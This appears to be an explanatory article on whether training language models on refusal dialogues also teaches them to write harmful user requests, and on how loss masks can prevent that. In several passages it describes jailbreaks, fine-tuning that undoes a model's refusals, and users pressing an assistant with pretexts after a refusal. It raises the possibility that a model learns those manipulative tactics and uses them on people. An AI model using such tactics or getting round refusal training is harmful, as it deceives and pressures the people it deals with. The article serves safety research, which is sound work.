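# Learning the User's Side of Harmful Dialogues in Language Model Pretraining

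## Refusal dialogues, turns and the pretraining loss

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of web pages, books and code. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably behave as an assistant. Fine-tuning comes later and uses far less data, mostly pairs of a prompt and a response. Models usually learn to answer questions, and to decline some of them, during fine-tuning.

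Some developers now teach refusal earlier, by adding refusal dialogues to the pretraining data. In these texts, a user makes a harmful request and an assistant turns it down. But pretraining ordinarily trains a model to predict every part of each document, so the model also gets practice at writing the harmful requests.

### One dialogue, token by token

Language models read and write tokens, which are short strings of characters, often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. In an invented dialogue, a user asks in 40 tokens how to get into a former partner's e-mail account without permission. The assistant replies in 80 tokens that it won't help because the account belongs to someone else, and offers advice on securing the user's own accounts.

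Role labels show where one speaker stops and the other starts. They can be words such as "User:" and "Assistant:", or special tokens that a developer reserves for the purpose. (The counts of 40 and 80 exclude the labels.) *Mask Your User Tokens* (2024), a blog post on fine-tuning, describes a common format in which one reserved token opens each turn, the name of the role follows, and another reserved token closes the turn. The model receives labels as tokens in the same stream as everything else, with no separate channel to mark the speaker. The labels can also vary between dialogues. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations, such as student and teacher, when they prepared RefuseWeb, their set of refusal dialogues.

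Pretraining turns the invented dialogue into 120 small prediction exercises. In each one the model has the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 (with natural logarithms); one to which it gave 0.01 costs 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the average cost over all the tokens falls:

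$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $N$ is 120 for the invented dialogue. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes pretraining in the same terms and adds that the ideal solution is the empirical next-token distribution, the share of times each token followed a given string in the training data. A model that minimised the loss perfectly would reproduce the frequencies of its corpus, including how often people labelled as users make particular requests.

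Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the total loss on the dialogue splits cleanly at the boundary between the turns:

$$-\log p(\text{dialogue}) = \underbrace{-\log p(\text{request})}_{40\text{ terms}}\; \underbrace{-\,\log p(\text{refusal}\mid\text{request})}_{80\text{ terms}}$$

The request's 40 loss terms shrink as the model gets better at writing harmful requests after the label "User:", and the refusal's 80 loss terms shrink as it gets better at declining them. Pretraining minimizes the sum of all these terms, which reduces both groups.

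A request's share of the tokens can understate its share of the loss, because refusals tend to be more formulaic than requests. Suppose, for illustration, that the average loss per token is 3.0 for a 40-token request and 1.0 for an 80-token refusal. The request then contributes 120 of the total loss of 200, so a third of the tokens accounts for 60 percent of the loss.

### What counts at each stage

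Chat fine-tuning, unlike pretraining, usually excludes the user's turn from the loss. Developers do this with a loss mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which tokens count. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a paper about a model architecture, gives formulas for both stages. Its pretraining formula averages the loss over every token after the first. Its fine-tuning formula averages only over the assistant's tokens and gives zero weight to those of the user, the system prompt and any tools. The model still reads the zero-weight tokens as context, so a refusal still depends on the request. With the illustrative numbers above, the loss on the invented dialogue is 200/120, or about 1.67, in pretraining and 80/80, or 1.0, in fine-tuning.

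One early documented case is Jais, a 13-billion-parameter model for Arabic and English. Sahu, Jia and colleagues (2023) write in *Jais and Jais-chat* that they fine-tuned it with the same objective as in pretraining but masked the loss on the prompt, as the developers of the earlier model Alpaca had done, to avoid penalising short responses. The English part of their fine-tuning data contains about 717 million words of prompts and 149 million words of responses, so without the mask, prompts would have made up more than four fifths of the English words in the loss.

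The Jais fine-tuning set includes 21,936 English safety examples in which the response is always a polite rejection. The prompts average about 10 words and the responses about 57, so the request makes up about 15 percent of the words, compared with a third in the invented dialogue. The share of the loss that falls on a harmful request therefore depends a good deal on how long the requests and refusals are.

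Developers still follow this custom. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model for code and general chat, which its developers fine-tuned in two versions. For the version that answers directly, the loss covers every assistant turn, and all other tokens are masked. For the version that reasons before answering, the loss covers only the final assistant turn and its reasoning, so earlier assistant turns serve only as context. The fine-tuning data includes refusals. If it had included the invented dialogue, the 40 tokens of the request would have added nothing to the loss in either version.

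Developers give practical reasons for the mask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that computing loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead a model to memorise prompts instead of learning to answer them. *Mask Your User Tokens* argues that a deployed assistant only has to write the assistant's tokens, so training shouldn't use the model's limited capacity on the rest. Neither reason concerns harmful content. The mask keeps harmful requests out of the loss only because it keeps all requests out.

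Fine-tuning doesn't always use the mask. The same blog post found that several popular tutorials of May 2024 trained on every token of the conversation, including the user's. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, tells users to turn on a setting if they want loss only on the assistant's messages. Someone who copies a script without reading it closely may well train on both sides of the dialogue without noticing.

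### Why refusals moved into pretraining

The argument for moving refusal dialogues into pretraining is that later safety training is easily undone. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned several 1.7-billion-parameter models on ordinary chats mixed with some safety examples. Afterwards, all of the models had low attack success rates (the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully). The researchers then fine-tuned the models again on harmless school mathematics problems. The attack success rate of the model with standard pretraining nearly quadrupled, while the rates of the models with safety data in their pretraining rose only slightly.

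Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, start from the same worry. They cite evidence that safety fine-tuning often changes little beyond the first few tokens of a response, which would explain why harmless later training can undo it. Their interventions include adding pairs of requests and refusals to the pretraining corpus, so that the model learns to refuse during pretraining. They describe the interventions as ordinary text that the model predicts, with no change to the training loss. This implies that the request in a refusal dialogue counts toward the loss like any other text.

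In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trains on prompts, reasoning and answers in chat format. They explicitly compute the loss over all tokens, including the prompt, because this follows the pretraining objective. By default, about a quarter of their prompts are unsafe, and the pool includes jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a refusal. The models were therefore trained to write jailbreaks as well as to answer them safely. Even so, the attack success rate fell by 72 to 81 percent from that of the base models across three model sizes. This is decent evidence that loss on harmful prompts need not undermine a safety intervention, but it doesn't show whether masking those prompts would have made the models safer or made no difference.

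Developers seem to include the user's turns in the loss because of how pretraining normally works, not out of carelessness. Most pretraining text, such as web pages and novels, has no turns to mask, so training programs built for it compute the loss on every token. When developers add dialogues to the mixture, the same rule applies unless they deliberately mask the user's turns.

### Learning to be the requester

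A model that pretrains on refusal dialogues may also learn to play the user, and this may do harm. The learning is less in doubt than the harm, because researchers deliberately use the same mechanism to build user simulators. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on WildChat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, with the loss on the user's turns, so that others could test assistants against the simulated user. The loss also covered the token that ends each turn, which taught the model when to stop talking, and another special token let the simulated user end the conversation.

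Refusal dialogues in a pretraining corpus are a much weaker version of this. The model is also trained on the refusals and an enormous amount of unrelated text, and fine-tuning that masks the user's turns usually follows. The direct test would be to pretrain two models on the same refusal dialogues, one with loss on the user's turns and one without, and compare them. No one appears to have published this test. The available evidence is indirect, and it is more relevant to some of three easily confused harms than to others.

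The most obvious consequence is that the model writes harmful requests when placed in the user's role. This can happen when an input ends with the label "User:" or whenever the model has to predict what a person will type next. A model good at this could produce attack prompts in bulk. How much that matters depends on how hard such prompts are to get elsewhere, and they might also be useful to someone testing an assistant's defences.

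A model might also learn to pressure and manipulate after a refusal. People who are refused often come back with a pretext or a claim of authority, or break the request into innocent-looking pieces. The invented dialogue cannot teach this because it stops at the refusal. If it continued with the user claiming that the account is actually shared, the loss on those added tokens would fall as the model got better at responding to a refusal with a plausible excuse. This skill could generalize more widely than the ability to write a harmful request, because an AI system acting on someone's behalf is also refused, both by people and by other systems. Whether it does generalize is a separate empirical question, and single-exchange refusal data gives little reason to expect it.

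The remaining possibility is that the model's behavior as the assistant changes, even if nobody ever asks it to play the user. The same weights produce both parts, so training on one can affect the other. One possible explanation comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), which defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts. The paper draws on the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, because identifying the speaker makes the next token easier to predict, and that later training builds the assistant from parts of them. If this is right, each refusal dialogue with loss on both turns trains the model to simulate the requester as well as the assistant, and the assistant might inherit part of the requester's persona.

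The hypothesis leaves open the size and even the direction of the effect. Ordinary web text already contains plenty of people who want harmful things, so a few more may make no difference. The role labels may keep the user and assistant characters separate. Learning to predict harmful requests could even help the assistant recognise them early, in which case masking the user's turn would make the model somewhat less safe. Attack success rates, which most safety papers report, would reveal a change in the assistant's conduct but not the other two harms, because a standard safety test never has the model write the user's side.

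## What a model learns from predicting the harmful request

Write $u$ for the request and $a$ for the refusal. The split between the two turns is then

$$\log p(u,a) = \log p(u) + \log p(a \mid u)$$

The term $\log p(a \mid u)$ takes the request as given, so being able to write a request doesn't improve a model's score on it. The model learns from $\log p(u)$ what people ask for when they want something harmful, how they word it and which excuses they give first.

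Because the request follows a role label, the model also learns how often each kind of request comes after that label. Suppose 90% of the passages that follow "User:" in a corpus are harmful requests because the developer added refusal dialogues and few other chats. A model that fitted this corpus perfectly would write a harmful request in 90% of user turns, even if real users rarely make such requests. Adding ordinary chats lowers this proportion, and masking the requests keeps them from counting toward it.

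### When the user comes back

A second exchange adds two more terms:

$$\log p(u_1,a_1,u_2,a_2) = \log p(u_1) + \log p(a_1 \mid u_1) + \log p(u_2 \mid u_1,a_1) + \log p(a_2 \mid u_1,a_1,u_2)$$

The term for $u_2$ trains the model to predict what a person writes after a refusal, so what it learns depends on how people in the data respond. The model gets better at pressing on if they come back with excuses, and at backing down if they apologise or change the subject. Even a dialogue that stops at the refusal teaches the model a little if the developer marks the end of each document with a special token, because the model learns to predict that the conversation ends once the assistant has declined.

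Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, deliberately trained models on later user turns. They fine-tuned base models to predict each user turn in several hundred thousand real ChatGPT conversations, given a brief summary of what the user wanted and the conversation so far. They tested, among other things, whether the simulated user kept to its original aim when the assistant suggested doing something else. This persistence is useful in a simulator, but in a conversation about a former partner's e-mail, it means continuing to press for help after the assistant refuses.

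The wording of the assistant's refusals may also affect what the model learns about users. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts refusals by the social signals they send. Even among replies about suicide and self-harm, the most compassionate in its sample, about 40 percent took a negative stance toward the user. The paper suggests that users who feel condemned may contest the refusal. If so, multi-turn data with preachy refusals would also contain more argumentative users for the model to learn from. This is a conjecture, because the paper didn't measure how users responded.

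### The request's share of the loss, and of the learning

The request accounted for 60 percent of the loss in the invented dialogue, assuming losses of 3.0 nats per user token and 1.0 per assistant token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). These figures are illustrative, but 3.0 is within the range that Naous and colleagues measured on user turns the models had not trained on. They report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. Two base models had perplexities of about 38 and 98, or 3.6 and 4.6 nats per token. After training on user turns, their losses fell to 2.1 and 1.7 nats, though some of that drop probably came from adapting to the chat format.

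A lower figure for the assistant is also reasonable if a model wrote the refusals. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024), answers written by language models had much lower perplexity than human answers to the same questions. If a model also wrote the requests, the gap between the turns narrows and 60 percent is probably too high.

However, part of a text can account for much of the loss without accounting for much of the learning, since some tokens are impossible to predict. *Rho-1* (2024) tracked the loss on individual tokens while a one-billion-parameter model trained on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. Only 26 percent of the tokens showed a notable fall in loss. Another 11 percent had high loss throughout, probably because they were inherently uncertain. A harmful request contains many such tokens, such as those that specify whose account it is or which excuse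 the user offers. They keep adding to the loss long after the model has learned whatever it can from them.

The loss also overstates how hard an expensive token pushes on the model. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction where a small change increases the loss fastest. *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on a different kind of training, gives the size of the push at the model's output as $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. The push can therefore never exceed 2, while the loss has no upper limit. A loss of 3.0 nats means $p \approx 0.05$, and a loss of 1.0 means $p \approx 0.37$. If every token has its turn's average loss, the request's share of the total push is

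$$\frac{40 \times 0.95}{40 \times 0.95 + 80 \times 0.63} \approx 0.43$$

So the tokens that account for 60 percent of the loss account for 43 percent of the gradient at the output. Their share of the weight update may differ, because gradients from different tokens can reinforce one another or cancel out.

What a model learns from a document can also depend on very few of the document's tokens. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, then tried to trace its answers back to the documents it had learned them from. In one test, a standard method that averaged over all of a document's tokens found about 1 percent of the right documents. When they corrected for the $(1-p)$ factor and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, the method found all of them. By analogy, the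 few words in a request that name the goal could matter more than the rest of it, although invented facts are very different from harmful requests.

A developer could not tell from a falling average loss on user turns whether the model had learned to write "How do I" or to devise a convincing pretext. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that, on a synthetic task with one correct answer per example, individual tokens went from near guesswork to almost no loss at different times, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

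### What a mask leaves in place

Masking the request removes the training to write it, but the model can still learn to read it. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state at every token. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at each later token use the hidden states of earlier ones. The prediction of a word in the refusal therefore depends on what the model computed over the request, and when the prediction is poor, training adjusts that earlier computation too.

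Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, set this out formally. Let $g_{i,t}$ be the part of the gradient that comes from the loss on token $t$ and passes through the computation at an earlier position $i$. For the invented dialogue, leaving out the labels and the averaging, the gradient is

$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\sum_{i<t\le 40} g_{i,t}}_{\text{loss on the request}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i\le 40<t} g_{i,t} \;+ \sum_{40<i<t} g_{i,t}}_{\text{loss on the refusal}}$$

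Masking the loss on the request removes the 780 terms in the first sum but leaves the 3,200 terms that link a request token to a refusal token. Each of these remaining terms adjusts how the model processes the request so that it predicts the refusal better. The terms differ in size, so the counts don't measure how much the model learns this way. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) presents a pretraining method that relies on such terms and reports that it improved recognition of toxic text without making the models produce more of it.

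Wu and colleagues tested how much this path matters by cutting it, so that the loss on a token could no longer change the computation at earlier positions. On an artificial task that required the model to prepare values in advance, the error was 0.016 with ordinary training and 0.97 with the path cut, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. In small language models such as GPT-2, the cut made much less difference, because the features that helped predict the next token were mostly the same ones that helped predict later tokens. The difference grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

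In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that the hidden state at a user token has to both predict the next token and provide context for later ones, and that these jobs compete for capacity. Masking would remove the first job and leave the hidden state free for comprehension. This is a theoretical argument that they did not test. The GPT-2 result suggests that the two jobs mostly coincide in small models. If so, masking would free up little capacity there, and it might even remove useful training, since learning to predict a request could help build the features that the refusal relies on. The jobs may compete in larger models. None of these experiments used refusal dialogues.

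### Recognising harm and declining it

Refusing a harmful request involves recognising that it is harmful and then declining. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for these two steps inside three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. Hidden states at the last token of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the label tokens that follow it grouped mainly by whether the model went on to refuse. Leaving out the label tokens lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96 to 59 percent.

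The researchers then computed a direction for each property by subtracting one group's average hidden state from another's, and added it to the model's hidden states as it ran. To compare the directions' effects, they followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now classified the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This is better evidence than the grouping alone that the model encodes harmfulness and refusal separately, because the two directions had different effects on the same question.

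Later work supports the separation, with some corrections. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions differ in certain layers, and that this pattern holds in five model families. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found them nearly unrelated in a reasoning model, with a cosine of 0.16 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap). Its steering experiment changed a third of a Qwen model's replies, but a similar effect on a Llama model disappeared under a stricter control.

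A low cosine can also be misleading. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) first interpreted a cosine of about 0.1 as evidence that refusal responds to something other than harm, but withdrew the claim after separating harmful content from alarming wording. Harmful prompts still drew refusals every time, even without the alarming words. The low cosine had come largely from harmless prompts that sounded dangerous and were also refused. Zhao, Huang and colleagues also report a cosine of around 0.1 for one model, so their steering experiment is better evidence for their claim than that number.

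In an experiment that bears more directly on masking, they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, using up to 400 examples and computing the loss only on the responses. The models began to comply with harmful requests they had not trained on, yet their internal representation of those requests as harmful hardly changed. Training with the request masked can therefore change what the assistant does while leaving its recognition of harm largely intact. The experiment did not include a comparison run with loss on the request, and fine-tuning a finished chat model on 400 examples is very different from pretraining. It also can't show which stage of training produced the recognition.

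### The case for concern

The worry about training with loss on harmful requests depends on three premises: that the loss makes a model more likely to write such requests after a user label, that someone can get the model to write the user's turn, and that either what it writes there does harm or the tendency carries over to the assistant's turns.

Minimising the loss on harmful requests raises the probability the model assigns to them, almost by definition. The size of the increase is much less certain. Naous and colleagues saw large gains when they trained only on user turns, but in pretraining, refusal dialogues are usually a small part of a corpus that already contains a great deal of harmful language.

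In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had a language model label three million pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, three large collections of web text. It rated between 2.1 and 4.1 percent of the pages as toxic, meaning that they promoted or enabled harm. When the researchers gave six base models the openings of toxic passages, the models' continuations were toxic about 76 percent of the time. Base models evidently don't need refusal dialogues to learn to write this kind of material.

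If 2 percent of a trillion-token corpus is toxic, it contains 20 billion toxic tokens. A million refusal dialogues with 40-token requests would add 40 million, or 0.2 percent of that amount. This difference in scale is a strong objection for a developer who trains on lightly filtered web text. It is weaker for one who removes most harmful pages first, because the refusal dialogues may then supply much of the remaining harmful language. Web pages also seldom take the form of a request to an assistant, and hardly ever show someone arguing with one after a refusal. A small number of dialogues could teach the model those forms even if they add little to its knowledge of harmful subjects.

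Anyone who controls the whole input can easily get the model to write the user's turn. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) does it by placing the user's role label after an assistant's answer and letting the same model continue. People who download a model's weights can always do this. A company that offers a model only through a chat window can make it harder by inserting the labels itself and stopping generation at the end of the assistant's turn.

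The claim that learning to predict harmful requests causes harm is the most doubtful part of the case. A request for a bomb recipe contains no recipe, and in a refusal dialogue the assistant doesn't supply one. Someone who made the model produce a thousand such requests would learn very little about bombs. For dangerous technical knowledge, then, training a model to predict the request seems a minor concern compared with training it to predict any web page that gives the instructions.

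That reasoning doesn't cover harms that consist of the words themselves. If a user pastes in a threatening message to a former partner and asks for a more frightening version, the request already contains a threat. The same is true of harassment, and of manipulation, especially when the user flatters or pressures the assistant after a refusal, because the model could use the same tactics on a person. A developer with a limited budget for masking would do best to start with these requests and the user's later turns.

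What the model learns may also stay tied to the role label, so that it writes like a harmful requester only in the user's position. Ye and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the label has such a strong effect. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify a role from a model's hidden states, using identical web passages under different labels so that only the label distinguished the roles. They then took the user's side of 200 real conversations and relabelled it as the output of a software tool. The text's style affected the probes' results more than its label did. Across four models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76 to 88 percent that the text came from a user, and at most 20 percent that it came from a tool.

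This weakens the label as a barrier between roles, but it doesn't show that the roles blend together. When Ye and colleagues removed every label from a sample conversation, the probes still identified the model's own reasoning almost as clearly as before. Roles can stay distinct because they sound different, and a polite refusal sounds little like a demand for someone's password. The probes also measure how a finished chat model represents text it reads, not whether practice at writing one role changes what it writes in another. Testing that would need experiments on traits that cross between roles.

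The format of refusal dialogues may further weaken the link between harmful requests and the "User:" label. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models trained to tell trusted instructions from user input relied partly on shortcuts, including how close a passage was to the start of the text. In a single-exchange refusal dialogue the request always comes first, so a model could associate harmful requests with the start of a document as much as with "User:". RefuseWeb, the dataset that Maini and colleagues built, may also weaken the link because it replaces "User" with names and occupations. These varied labels should help the refusals carry over to new settings, but when loss is applied to both turns, they also train the model to write harmful requests as a student, a teacher or anyone else whose label appears.

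## How to leave the user's turn out of the loss

A loss mask is the simplest case of a weighted loss, in which every token has its own weight:

$$L = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{t=1}^{N} w_t\,\ell_t, \qquad \ell_t = -\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the token at position $t$, $w_t$ is that token's weight, and dividing by $Z$ turns the sum into an average. Ordinary pretraining sets every weight to 1 and $Z$ to the number of tokens. To mask the request in the invented dialogue, a developer sets the weights of the request's 40 tokens to 0 and leaves the weights of the refusal's 80 tokens at 1.

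Weights between 0 and 1 are also possible. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave prompts and responses separate weights in fine-tuning and tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In pretraining, a fractional weight on harmful requests would work much like deleting some of them. Take the corpus in which 90 percent of the passages after "User:" are harmful requests. If those have weight $w$ and the harmless ones have weight 1, a model that fits the corpus perfectly writes a harmful request in this share of user turns:

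$$\frac{0.9\,w}{0.9\,w + 0.1}$$

A weight of 0.2 gives 64 percent, and even 0.01 gives 8 percent. If the corpus contains no harmless user turns, any weight above zero eventually has the same result, because the model has nothing else to learn after that label.

A developer can also train against the request by replacing $\ell_t$ with $-\log(1-p_t)$. This unlikelihood loss falls as the token becomes less probable. It reverses the direction of the push at the model's output and changes its size from $2(1-p)$ to $2p$. If the model gives probability 0.9 to "I" after "How do", and 0.05 to the word that names the victim, the loss pushes "I" down by 1.8 and the victim's name by only 0.1. It therefore acts most strongly on ordinary phrasing that harmless requests share. Wang and colleagues tried both a mask and an unlikelihood loss on toxic text. They used the unlikelihood loss only on sentences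 that a classifier scored above 0.99, because using it more widely made the model slightly worse. The mask is the safer choice for a whole user turn, since most of the turn is ordinary English.

### Building the mask

The developer first has to find where each turn begins and ends. This is easy while the dialogue is still a list of turns labeled by speaker. A script can tokenize each turn separately and record who wrote each token.

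The training program then takes two arrays of equal length. The input array holds the tokens that the model reads, and the label array, which starts as a copy of it, holds the tokens the model should predict. To mask a token, the developer changes its label to -100, which PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, ignores by default. An ignored label adds nothing to the gradient. The input array stays the same. *Mask Your User Tokens* works through a conversation with two exchanges and 51 tokens. Only the two replies and the token that closes each keep their labels, for a total of 12 tokens.

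The output at each position predicts the next token, so the labels have to move one place relative to the inputs. Some libraries do this internally, and a developer who also does it by hand trains the model to predict two tokens ahead. Another easy mistake is to line up the mask with the inputs instead of the labels, which drops the first token of the refusal from the loss and counts one token too many at the end. Losing the first token matters because it often determines whether the reply will be a refusal.

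A dialogue with several exchanges needs only one pass through the model. The model predicts each token only from earlier ones, so its prediction of the second reply depends on the first exchange and the user's follow-up, just as it would if the developer had split the dialogue into two training examples. Including every assistant turn in the loss isn't always wise, though. If the assistant gives in to pressure in its second reply and recovers in its third, the developer will want to mask the second reply along with the user's turns.

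That leaves the labels and the tokens that close each turn. Each teaches something different if it counts:

| Tokens | What the model learns if they count |
|---|---|
| First user label | Dialogues open with a user |
| Request | What harmful requests say |
| End of the user's turn | How long requests run |
| Assistant label | An assistant answers next |
| Refusal | How to decline |
| End of the assistant's turn | When to stop |
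| User label after the refusal | The user comes back |

After the refusal itself, the token that ends the assistant's turn is the most important one to include in the loss. A model that never trained on it may keep writing after declining, possibly as the user. *Mask Your User Tokens* includes this token in the loss and masks all the speaker labels.

That scheme needs a reserved token to close the turn. If the labels are plain words, the next "User:" may be the only sign that the assistant has finished, and masking it removes the signal to stop. The developer can keep that label in the loss and mask everything the user says after it. The model then learns to end its turn without learning to write the user's, and the program that runs the model can stop generation when the label appears.

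If the user label is a reserved token, whoever runs the model can also block it from the output. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) points out this advantage for an invented token that marks contexts in which misbehaviour is allowed. A developer can block that token even though the model learned its meaning through ordinary next-token training.

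### What to divide by

Masking the request removes its 40 terms from the sum. The weight of each refusal token then depends on $Z$. When PyTorch averages a loss, it divides by the number of labels it didn't ignore, so $Z$ falls from 120 to 80 and each refusal token's weight rises by half, from 1/120 to 1/80. If the developer keeps $Z$ at 120, the weight stays the same. An experiment that compares training with and without the mask should keep this weight constant, or it will mix the effect of training less on requests with the effect of weighting refusals more.

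The formula that Chatterjee and colleagues use divides by the number of tokens with nonzero weight, however small that weight is. Raising the prompt's weight from 0 to 0.2 would therefore raise $Z$ from 80 to 120 and cut each refusal token's weight by a third. In practice this may matter less than it seems, because most training runs use the optimiser Adam or a relative of it, which scales each update by the recent size of the gradient. This scaling largely cancels a change that affects every token equally, but it can't cancel a change in the balance between documents.

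In pretraining, masking the user's turn barely changes the weight of the remaining tokens, because refusal dialogues share a batch with much other text. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports batches of 4.2 to 16.8 million tokens for two openly documented models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. If dialogues like the invented one make up 1 percent of a 4.2-million-token batch, the mask removes 14,000 tokens from the count and raises the weight of every remaining token by 0.3 percent.

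This assumes that the program averages the loss over the whole batch. When many processors share the work, each may average over its own portion first. A portion might be a single sequence of 4,096 tokens, and if it consisted entirely of refusal dialogues, its refusals would again count 50% more than text elsewhere in the batch. Summing the losses and dividing once by the total for the batch avoids this.

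### Precedents in pretraining

The clearest precedent for a mask in pretraining comes from work on memorisation rather than dialogue. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) uses a goldfish loss, which leaves out one token in every $k$, on average, to stop models from reciting their training data. The model isn't trained to predict those tokens, so it has to guess them when it recites a passage, and a wrong guess usually makes the rest diverge from the original. In the paper's example, a model that gives each token of a memorised 256-token passage a probability of 0.999 reproduces the whole passage 77 percent of the time. If a third of the tokens instead have a probability of 0.95, it succeeds 1 percent of the time. In an extreme test, the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 100 Wikipedia articles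 100 times over. With the ordinary loss it memorised 84 of them word for word, and with a quarter of the tokens masked it memorised none.

The same article often appears on many websites, and if each copy had different gaps, the model would eventually learn the entire text. Hans and colleagues therefore choose which tokens to mask by applying a hash, a fixed scrambling function, to the tokens just before each one, so a repeated passage always has the same gaps. Duplicates cause the same problem when masking requests. If a jailbreak is masked in a refusal dialogue but also appears in full on an ordinary web page, the model can still learn to write it.

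Apertus used the goldfish loss throughout pretraining, on 15 trillion tokens. The program masked about 2 percent of tokens as it loaded the data and averaged the loss over the rest. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the models resisted word-for-word recall even of texts they had trained on 128 times. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) also found that models trained with 2 percent of tokens masked did as well as or better than models trained with the ordinary loss on standard benchmarks. A developer can therefore use a token-level mask in a very large pretraining run without visible damage, but these results don't show what happens when the masked tokens are whole turns by one speaker.

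Apertus also leaves the end-of-document token out of the loss. With this masking, a model isn't trained to predict that a dialogue ends after the assistant refuses.

Masking slows learning slightly because the model learns from fewer tokens. When Hans and colleagues masked a quarter of tokens, their models lagged behind ordinary ones that had read the same amount of text, but caught up when both had trained on the same number of unmasked tokens. If dialogues make up 1 percent of a corpus, masking a third of their tokens would remove about 0.3 percent of the corpus from the loss, which is negligible.

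*Rho-1* chooses tokens by how useful they seem. Its developers first trained a reference model on a small, high-quality dataset. They then computed each token's excess loss:

$$\ell_{\text{excess}} = \ell_{\text{current model}} - \ell_{\text{reference model}}$$

The excess is large when the model in training predicts a token poorly but the reference model predicts it well. Only the 60 percent of tokens with the largest excess counted toward the loss for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and the top 70 percent for a larger one. After training on mathematical web text, the smaller model averaged 38.1 percent on nine mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 21.6 percent when every token counted. Some of that gain may come from the reference data, which was partly written by GPT models, rather than from dropping tokens.

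This rule might unintentionally mask some requests in refusal dialogues. A reference model trained on polite, curated text would predict a harmful request poorly, so the request's excess loss would be low and many of its tokens would be left out of the loss. Training the reference model on text full of jailbreaks would have the opposite effect. This follows from the formula, but the researchers didn't test it.

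### Where the speakers get lost

Pretraining data usually has no record of who is speaking. A typical pipeline stores documents as plain text, joins them into one long run of tokens and cuts it into fixed-length sequences. By then, "User:" in a refusal dialogue looks the same as "User:" in a software manual.

A 4,096-token sequence holds about 30 of the invented dialogues, and the cut between two sequences can easily fall in the middle of a user's request. The next sequence then starts with the rest of the request but no label, so a script that searches each sequence for labels would include those tokens in the loss. The developer can avoid this by building the mask before packing the documents and carrying it with the tokens through every later step.

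Even then, a tokenizer can merge characters from both sides of a turn boundary into one token. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, had a similar problem when they transferred labels from one tokenizer to another. They marked the whole token if it contained any of the text they wanted to filter. The same rule would suit requests, since losing the occasional token of a refusal's label does little harm.

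Packing can also create exchanges that nobody wrote. Unless the training code blocks attention between documents, as Apertus's does, each dialogue becomes context for the next. If a developer packs refusal dialogues together and includes the users' requests in the loss, training teaches the model to follow a refusal with another harmful request, even though each user in the data made only one.

Dialogues scraped from the web are the hardest case. Forum threads, interviews and pasted chat logs all mark speakers differently, and a novel may leave the reader to infer who is speaking. It is also unclear which speaker to mask, because the person replying in a forum thread may be the one who writes a threat.

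### Masking by speaker or by risk

A speaker mask covers everything the user says, harmful or not, and nothing anyone else says. A risk mask covers each sentence or token that a classifier scores above a threshold. It works on any document, including those without speakers, but the classifier makes mistakes.

Masking a harmless sentence by mistake does little damage, because the model only misses some practice at predicting it. Wang and colleagues could therefore set a very low threshold. They added about 212 million tokens of Reddit text to a pretraining run and masked every sentence with a toxicity score above 0.0001, which came to 115 million tokens, or just over half. Failing to mask a harmful sentence matters more, because the model is then trained to predict it.

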